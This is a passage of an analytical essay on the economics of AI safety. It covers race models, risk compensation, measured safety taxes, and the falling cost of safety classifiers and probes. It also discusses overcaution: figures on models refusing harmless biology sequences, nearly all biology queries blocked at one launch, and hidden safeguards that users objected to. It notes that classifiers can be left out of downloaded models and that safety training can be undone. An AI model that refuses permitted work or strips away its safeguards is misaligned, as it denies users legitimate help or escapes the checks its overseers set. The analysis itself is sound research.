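Jensen and colleagues show how cheaper computing power can make this worse. In one of their examples, performance increases with the square root of the computing power used for it, and so does safety if performance stays the same. If a developer quadruples the computing power used for each, performance doubles. The extra computing power for safety also doubles the odds of avoiding disaster, but better performance lowers them. If θ is 1.5, odds of 9 to 1 fall to about 6.4 to 1, so the chance of avoiding disaster drops from 90 to 86 per cent. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises to 93 per cent.

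Safety research also raises the question of who will pay for work that rivals can use free, as clean-technology research does in Hoel and de Zeeuw's model. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a broker that would arrange cooperation between AI companies and charge a fee to fund alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. If sharing computing power and data raised the value of two companies from 100 to 110 each, they would gain 20 in total. A fee of 4 would leave them 16, so they should still be willing to cooperate.

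However, the same cooperation could speed up the development of dangerous systems. The proposal therefore requires a fee high enough to make up for this acceleration but low enough that companies use the broker instead of dealing with each other directly.

### How a lower cost can replace trust

Askell and colleagues describe a developer's choice as depending on how much it trusts its rival. Being careful is worthwhile if it has a higher expected payoff than carelessness, given how likely the developer thinks its rival is to be careful too.

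Some invented figures illustrate how a lower cost affects this choice. A careless developer gets 8 if its rival is careful and 2 if its rival is careless. A careful developer gets 12 if its rival is careful and 3 if its rival is careless, minus the cost of care in either case.

| Cost of care | Payoff if both are careful | Payoff if careful alone | Trust needed to be careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | −3 | No amount is enough |
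| 3 | 9 | 0 | More than 67% |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | More than 33% |
| 0.5 | 11.5 | 2.5 | None |

At a safety cost of 6, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. At 3, a developer will be careful if it thinks there is more than a two-in-three chance that its rival will be. At 0.5, it will be careful whatever its rival does. Cheaper safety can therefore encourage restraint among developers, as cheaper solar panels encouraged climate action among countries. It can help even before a developer would gain from being careful alone.

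Besides the cost of safety, Askell and colleagues list the advantage of being careless while a rival is careful. If that payoff rises from 8 to 20 because winning the race has become more valuable, no cost reduction in the table is enough to make restraint pay. Forgoing the system worth 50 raises a similar problem, because its main drawback is the advantage a rival might gain.

### How better safety can raise the risk

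If safety improves, a developer may respond by taking more risks. Suppose a developer would lose 100 in a disaster, and each step towards a more powerful system carries a 4 per cent risk of one. The developer therefore takes a step only if it would gain more than 4. Five available steps would each bring a gain that large, and another three would each bring between 3 and 4.

Better safety then cuts the risk per step to 3 per cent, and the developer takes all eight steps. The total risk of disaster rises from 18.5 to 21.6 per cent. These totals are lower than the simple sums of 20 and 24 per cent because a disaster ends the process. The developer considers the extra steps worthwhile, but the extra risk falls on everyone else too.

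The increase depends on how strongly the developer responds. If it had taken only six steps, the total risk would have fallen to 16.7 per cent. If better safety had cut the risk per step to 1 per cent, the developer would have needed to take at least 21 steps for the total risk to rise.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study this effect, known as risk compensation, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, two states compete to be the first to successfully deploy a powerful technology. Each can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a safer but less capable version, or wait until it knows more. A disaster harms both states and is worse for each than losing the race.

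In one of their examples, losing is three-tenths as bad as a disaster, and one state starts ahead. If the most capable version carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster, both states always deploy it. Above 17 per cent, the state that is behind can hold back. Above about 20 per cent, the leader can wait too, and if the other catches up, both deploy the safer version. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore lead two states that had been cautious to deploy the most capable version.

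Safety improvements are more likely to reduce total risk when states are more hostile. Hostile states may already be deploying their most capable systems, so better safety is less able to encourage them to take more risks. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing a small safety improvement until they have a larger one. They also suggest making a less powerful technology safer, so that states choose it over a more dangerous one. This resembles differential technology development, AI researchers' term for advancing safer technologies ahead of riskier ones.

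Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model with less alarming results. In this model, a breakthrough available to every company makes AI systems much cheaper to align. Competition can cancel out the whole safety benefit, because companies use the breakthrough to build more powerful systems at the old level of risk. But total risk rises above its original level only under restrictive assumptions, which the announcement describes as "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

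If companies have already pushed performance as far as they practically can, better safety reduces risk because they can't offset it by pushing performance much further. Modeling Cooperation concludes that small safety improvements may help most when companies are not very concerned about safety, and that more cautious companies need larger improvements. Risk compensation makes cheap safeguards less effective than they would otherwise be, but that isn't a good reason to stop developing them.

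### When faster safety research favours slowing down

After Amodei's September essay, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX said they supported slowing AI development, and more than 1,300 computer scientists called on the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

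In the model, each company chooses how quickly to improve its AI system, and safety research steadily raises the safe level of capability. If the leading system exceeds that level, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can race at full speed or pace themselves, advancing together only as fast as safety allows.

If safety research moves at half the companies' top speed, pacing means giving up half of their possible progress, but at nine-tenths of top speed it means giving up only a tenth. Faster safety research therefore makes safeguards cheaper and also reduces what a company loses by forgoing a capability, because the company can have the capability a little later instead of never. This is the best argument for extending catalytic cooperation to the more difficult kind of restraint.

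Fudenberg and Koh calculate when pacing and racing are stable. Let g be the speed of safety research as a share of top speed, α the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. In the simplest case, the risk of disaster per unit of time is the same however far the leading system is above the safe level. Pacing can then be stable if that risk is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and racing can be stable if it is at most (1 − g)α.

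The table applies these limits when α is 2, β is 1 and the risk is 0.3.

| Speed of safety research | Pacing needs a risk of at least | Racing needs a risk of at most | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Either |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing |

At a speed of 0.8, both companies would prefer pacing, but a company that slows down alone may just lose its lead. As in Barrett's 2022 model, the companies have to coordinate to reach the better outcome.

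Faster safety research doesn't always end the race. If the danger starts at zero and rises gradually as capabilities move past the safe level, racing can remain stable even when safety research is almost as fast as capability research. In that case, the leading system moves past the safe level very slowly, so racing is also less dangerous.

In the model, safety improvements favour pacing if they raise the safe level faster, but they could encourage racing if they make it less dangerous to exceed that level. The perverse result in *Safety Not Guaranteed* concerns improvements that make the riskiest deployments less dangerous. Neither model covers who would pay for the safety research.

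Pacing is also harder to sustain if companies can hide their most advanced systems, because a company that stops pacing itself can build a larger lead before its rival finds out. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists five legislative principles that Amodei proposed in November. They include placing outside evaluators in AI companies and giving them access like an employee's, which could make hidden progress easier to detect.

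### When the prize is a lead over rivals

A country that buys cheap solar panels doesn't make its neighbour's panels less useful. But an AI developer may value its system largely because it is better than a rival's, so a safeguard that helps the rival catch up can harm the developer that invented it.

This problem is worse between governments. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that the United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation because each hopes for a lead the other can't match. They think rapid progress on international rules may become possible only after a crisis. If they are right, cheap safety techniques could still spread between companies but would do little to persuade either government to give up a strategic capability.

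How much restraint reduces a developer's chance of winning depends on how much a small lead matters. Suppose two developers have equally good systems, and one gives up 4 per cent of its performance for safety. If each developer's chance of winning is proportional to its performance, the careful one's chance falls from 50 to 49 per cent. If the chance is proportional to performance raised to the twentieth power, it falls to 31 per cent. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that races in which small leads matter more are usually more dangerous.

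AI may not be this kind of race. Askell and colleagues point out that companies entering a market later can use the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and face less uncertainty about regulation. AI development may also continue indefinitely, with no point at which the winner takes everything. The comparison with solar power works better if a temporary lead is less valuable.

### Time and regulation

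Early buyers and governments had decades to make solar power cheap, but AI developers may have much less time to do the same for safety. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes a limited period in which large organisations are well ahead of the AI models available to everyone and can learn to manage powerful systems before the same abilities become widespread. The paper even suggests that a safe organisation might help by investing heavily in AI, because a longer lead would give it more time for safety research.

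After that period, later adopters could include people with small computing budgets. Cheap safeguards would help those who want to use AI responsibly, but someone trying to build a biological weapon would refuse a safeguard even if it were free.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that AI companies should be trusted to restrain themselves, and notes that Anthropic is leading the race while preparing to sell shares to the public. Governments could instead change what is profitable. According to Askell and colleagues, regulation and liability make safety failures expensive for drug companies, so they don't usually race to cut corners on safety.

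Cheaper safety could make rules requiring it easier to introduce, even if it never becomes profitable by itself. Second Thoughts argues that technical progress can make new regulation possible. Its example is that a government can't sensibly require companies to label AI-generated content with a reliable watermark until somebody invents one. If a watermark cost a company 3 units and brought it no benefit, no company would adopt it voluntarily, but a law requiring it would meet much less resistance than if the watermark cost 10.

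## What AI safety techniques cost, and whether later developers adopt them

In 2022 OpenAI reported that it had made its language model GPT-3 much better at doing what people asked, using less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to build it. The training reduced the model's performance on some other tasks, and this loss is an early measurement of the safety tax. Researchers have since measured the tax on newer models, but their methods usually differ.

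### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, so it might follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI changed this. About 40 contractors wrote good answers and ranked answers from the model. The researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings, then adjusted GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly. They called the result InstructGPT.

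InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this an alignment tax. They reduced it by mixing some of the original next-word training into the new training. The resulting model beat GPT-3 on one of the tests but still did worse on translation and two reading tests.

The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The final training run for the largest version took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. For OpenAI's customers, this training was therefore a much more efficient use of computing than building a larger model, whatever its effect on reading test scores.

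InstructGPT's training looks like a good example of joint goods, but the private benefit was mostly that the model followed instructions. It invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer had to come from a given text. It also wrote about 25 per cent less toxic text when asked to be respectful, but not without that request, and it followed harmful instructions in most cases. A developer could adopt the technique for its commercial value and leave much of the safety problem unsolved.

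### What safety training does to reasoning

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how training such a model to refuse harmful requests affects it. They started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it on 1,000 safety examples containing either short refusals or longer passages of reasoning.

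| Model | Average score on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 41% | 17% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63% | 60% |
| s1.1-32B with short refusals | 32% | 1% |
| s1.1-32B with longer reasoning | 56% | 31% |

The short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points, leaving the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. The longer examples lowered accuracy by only 7 points but removed only about half of the harmful answers. For each 10-point reduction in harmful answers, accuracy fell by about 5 points with the short refusals and about 2.4 with the longer examples. The size of a safety tax is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much safety improved.

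The tax also varied between models. Training on the longer examples lowered a DeepSeek model's score on a science test by 1 point. It lowered the score of a third model, LIMO, by 8 points, and LIMO then gave slightly more harmful answers than before. Huang and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek model lost less because the examples came from another DeepSeek model and so resembled its own writing.

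The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips. But a company that sells a model for its reasoning would care much more about 7 points of accuracy than about the training time.

Researchers have proposed many ways to reduce the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), earlier methods reduced the tax but left a slight loss. *SAVeR²* (November 2026) proposes training on moderately difficult examples with rewards that a program can check. It defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance, so this measure leaves out any increase in refusals of harmless questions.

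### The falling cost of safety classifiers

A developer can also check a model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. Anthropic does this with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) acknowledges that an early prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that an improved version added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

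A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared a system of the 2025 type with three newer designs.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 type = 100) | Refusals per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 type | 100 | 73 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 38 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 36 |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 3.5 | 50 |

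Having a classifier read the question and answer together improved protection but raised the cost by half. The next design added a cheaper classifier that checks every conversation and passes about a tenth of them to a better one that costs three times as much. The average conversation then costs 1.3 times as much to check as with the cheaper classifier alone, instead of 3 times as much if the better one checked them all. Newer models and better engineering reduced the cost further.

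The final design replaces the low-compute classifier with a probe, a simple formula that checks calculations the protected model has already done for signs of danger. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, a probe needs about 20,000 times less computing than even a small separate model. Testers found serious weaknesses less often in each new design, so Anthropic did not save computing by accepting worse protection.

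Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that its system would add about 1 per cent to computing if it protected Claude Opus 4, and gives a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent. It describes this rate as an 87 per cent drop from the original system, based on the 2025 figure of 0.38 per cent. However, when Cunningham and colleagues tested a system of the 2025 type, it refused 0.073 per cent of queries, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The last step in the new system's development raised refusals from 0.036 to 0.05 per cent while cutting the computing needed by a factor of eight.

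### Too few points for a learning rate

The classifiers provide the best data in AI safety on how a technique's burden changes over time. There are two dated figures for the extra computing they need, 23.7 per cent in January 2025 and about 1 per cent in January 2026. The four designs in the table add detail, but they come from a single research project. InstructGPT provides one figure for a different technique. The reasoning studies provide several, but they use different models, tests and safety data, so a lower figure in a later study needn't mean that the burden has fallen.

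Calculating a learning rate also requires a measure of cumulative production. For classifiers, the nearest equivalent might be the number of conversations they have screened. If that number grew tenfold during the year, a fall from 23.7 to 1 per cent would imply a learning rate of 61 per cent. If it grew a thousandfold, the rate would be 27 per cent, close to the figure for solar panels between 2004 and 2019. Either curve would fit perfectly because there are only two data points.

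Experience may not explain why the cost fell. Anthropic's researchers reduced it by finding better designs, which other developers can read about without having screened any conversations.

### Higher costs for more capable models

A more capable model may need more cautious safeguards. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent queries on some topics to a less capable model, which is better for users than giving no answer. Anthropic deliberately made the safeguards cautious, and they triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. This is hard to compare with the January figure of 0.05 per cent, which counts individual queries. Suppose a session contained 20 queries on average, and the safeguards affected one query in each session where they triggered. If they triggered in close to 5 per cent of sessions, they affected about 0.25 per cent of queries,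 five times the January rate. If they triggered in 1 per cent, the two rates were the same.

The new safeguards also covered more areas, including cybersecurity. Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biology tasks, and Anthropic launched it with almost all biology queries blocked, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while researchers improved the classifiers. In August, a retrained classifier cut biology interventions by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so much of the burden still fell on professional biologists.

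Average refusal rates hide this kind of concentration. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models on biological sequences, some of them toxins and others harmless.

| Model | Toxins refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |

Sonnet 5 refused only slightly more toxins than Opus 4.8 but more than five times as many harmless sequences. Haiku 4.5 refused neither toxins nor harmless sequences. Better discrimination between the two can clearly reduce a safeguard's burden on users, but the figures don't show that burden falling over time. An average over all of Claude's users would also be a very poor guide to the burden on a biologist who works with such sequences.

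### Cheaper models and more expensive safeguards

A safeguard can become cheaper every year and still take up a growing share of a developer's costs if its other costs fall faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for instance, it cost 30 cents a question for an AI model to score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, another model reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

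Suppose a batch of work costs $100 to run on a model, and a safeguard adds $10. The table compares a safeguard whose cost halves each year with one that always takes 10 per cent of the model's computing.

| | Model | Safeguard that halves in cost | As a share of the model's cost | Safeguard at 10% of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100 | $10 | 10% | $10 |
| After one year | $7.69 | $5 | 65% | $0.77 |
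| After two years | $0.59 | $2.50 | 423% | $0.06 |

After two years, the first safeguard costs a quarter of what it did at the start, but over four times as much as the model it protects. A developer who judges the safeguard's cost as a percentage of the model's might then drop it. The second safeguard remains as affordable as it was at the start.

The rate of decline is uncertain. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) bases the overall figure on five benchmarks, which are an imperfect guide to what customers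 pay for real work. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold. But even if the model's price fell only 3-fold a year, a safeguard whose cost halved each year would take up a growing share of the total cost.

Probes and separate classifiers should both become cheaper to run as AI costs fall, because a probe reuses the model's own calculations and a classifier is itself an AI model. Human testing does not get cheaper in the same way. Testers spent roughly 1,736 hours trying to get past the last design that Cunningham and colleagues compared. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, that would cost about $174,000, or 0.2 per cent of the budget for a $100 million model. If a later developer could build a similar model for $1 million, the same testing would cost 17 per cent of the budget.

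The cost of wrongful refusals doesn't fall as computing gets cheaper either, because the user loses the value of the answer. If an answer is worth $5 and the safeguard wrongly refuses 0.05 per cent of requests, the average loss is a quarter of a cent per request. That is 2.5 per cent of the price if a request costs 10 cents, and 25 per cent if it costs 1 cent.

This matters more for followers than for leaders. A leading company sells its newest abilities, so customers may keep paying high prices even as older abilities become cheap. A follower that sells last year's abilities at a low price has less room for testing by hand or for safeguards that annoy its users. Later buyers of solar panels did not face this problem, because they paid less for the whole product.

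### What other developers have taken up

Training with human feedback spread widely. Huang and colleagues list it among the industry's main methods for making models refuse harmful requests, and say companies have not widely adopted several alternatives that researchers proposed. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models, described a final training stage meant to make its R1 model both more helpful and less harmful. Ouyang and colleagues had warned that a technique with a high alignment tax might not be adopted. The spread of human feedback fits that warning, but doesn't show whether the low tax or the better product mattered more.

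A developer that has adopted a safety technique may still release unsafe models. A smaller reasoning model that DeepSeek built on Alibaba's Qwen gave harmful answers to 51 per cent of the harmful questions that Huang and colleagues asked, compared with 17 per cent for Qwen. Reasoning training seems to have removed much of the safety that Alibaba had already paid for, so DeepSeek would have had to pay again to restore it.

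Screening that takes little compute has also spread among the leading companies. OpenAI uses a quick filter to pick out conversations about biology and sends only those to a check that takes more compute. OpenAI described this system in 2025, so it can't have copied the idea from the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which cites those descriptions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), about Google's models, draws on earlier work by Anthropic researchers, which found that a probe backed by a larger classifier gives most of the protection for little extra compute. In that case knowledge spread between leading rivals, not from leaders to followers.

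Later developers can get some safety tools for free. Meta released Llama Guard, a model that screens questions and answers, in 2023. The British government's AI institute released Inspect, a program for running safety tests, in 2024. Alibaba released its own screening models, called Qwen3Guard, in 2025, so Chinese developers are suppliers as well as potential users. Huang and colleagues also published their safety examples. But these releases don't show how many developers use the tools.

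Screening conversations with a classifier works poorly for models that people can download, because they can leave the classifier out. Anthropic can check every conversation with Claude because Claude runs on computers Anthropic controls. Developers of downloadable models have to build safeguards into the model itself, through the kind of training that reduced reasoning scores in Huang and colleagues' experiments and that later training can undo. The roughly 24-fold fall in the cost of Anthropic's classifiers may therefore do little for these developers, whose restraint is the hardest to secure.

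Independent assessors have found large differences in safety between companies. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, published experts' grades for seven developers. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI failed. The experts graded what companies disclosed as well as what they did, so a secretive company could have done more for safety than its grade suggests. The grades can't show whether the weaker companies found safeguards too expensive or just didn't want them.

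### Low cost, customers or law

Anthropic developed its first classifiers because of its own safety policy, when they still added nearly a quarter to computing costs. Like the satellite builders who bought early solar cells, it had an unusual reason to pay. A later developer might adopt the version that adds 1 per cent because it costs less, or because the developer has adopted a similar policy or has more cautious customers.

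Customer demand can encourage or discourage the adoption of safety techniques. Customers wanted the obedience that InstructGPT's training produced, but they resented being sent to a weaker model. Joseph Perla, whose company directs requests to different AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. Anthropic responded with safeguards that could interrupt some users' cybersecurity work about 60 per cent less often. Their pressure was useful, but a less careful company could have satisfied the same customers by removing the safeguards.

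Users also objected when Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards that limited its help with building advanced AI models. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards visible, though a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms while the company refined its classifiers.

Differences in law make countries harder to compare. Since 2023 China has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment, which covers political content as well as other harms. Since August 2025 the European Union has required companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. If a Chinese or European developer trains its models to refuse certain requests, it may be doing so to comply with the law, and might have done the same even if it cost much more.

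The clearest evidence for catalytic cooperation would be a developer that rejected classifiers when they added 24 per cent to its computing costs and adopted them when they added 1 per cent, while its laws and customers stayed the same. OpenAI's filter isn't an example, because OpenAI was using it before Anthropic published the cheaper design. Google's probes are better evidence, but Google also had its own reasons to screen for dangerous requests. A fall in costs that reached some developers before others would be more informative, for instance if probes worked well on one company's models but needed another year of research on its competitor's.
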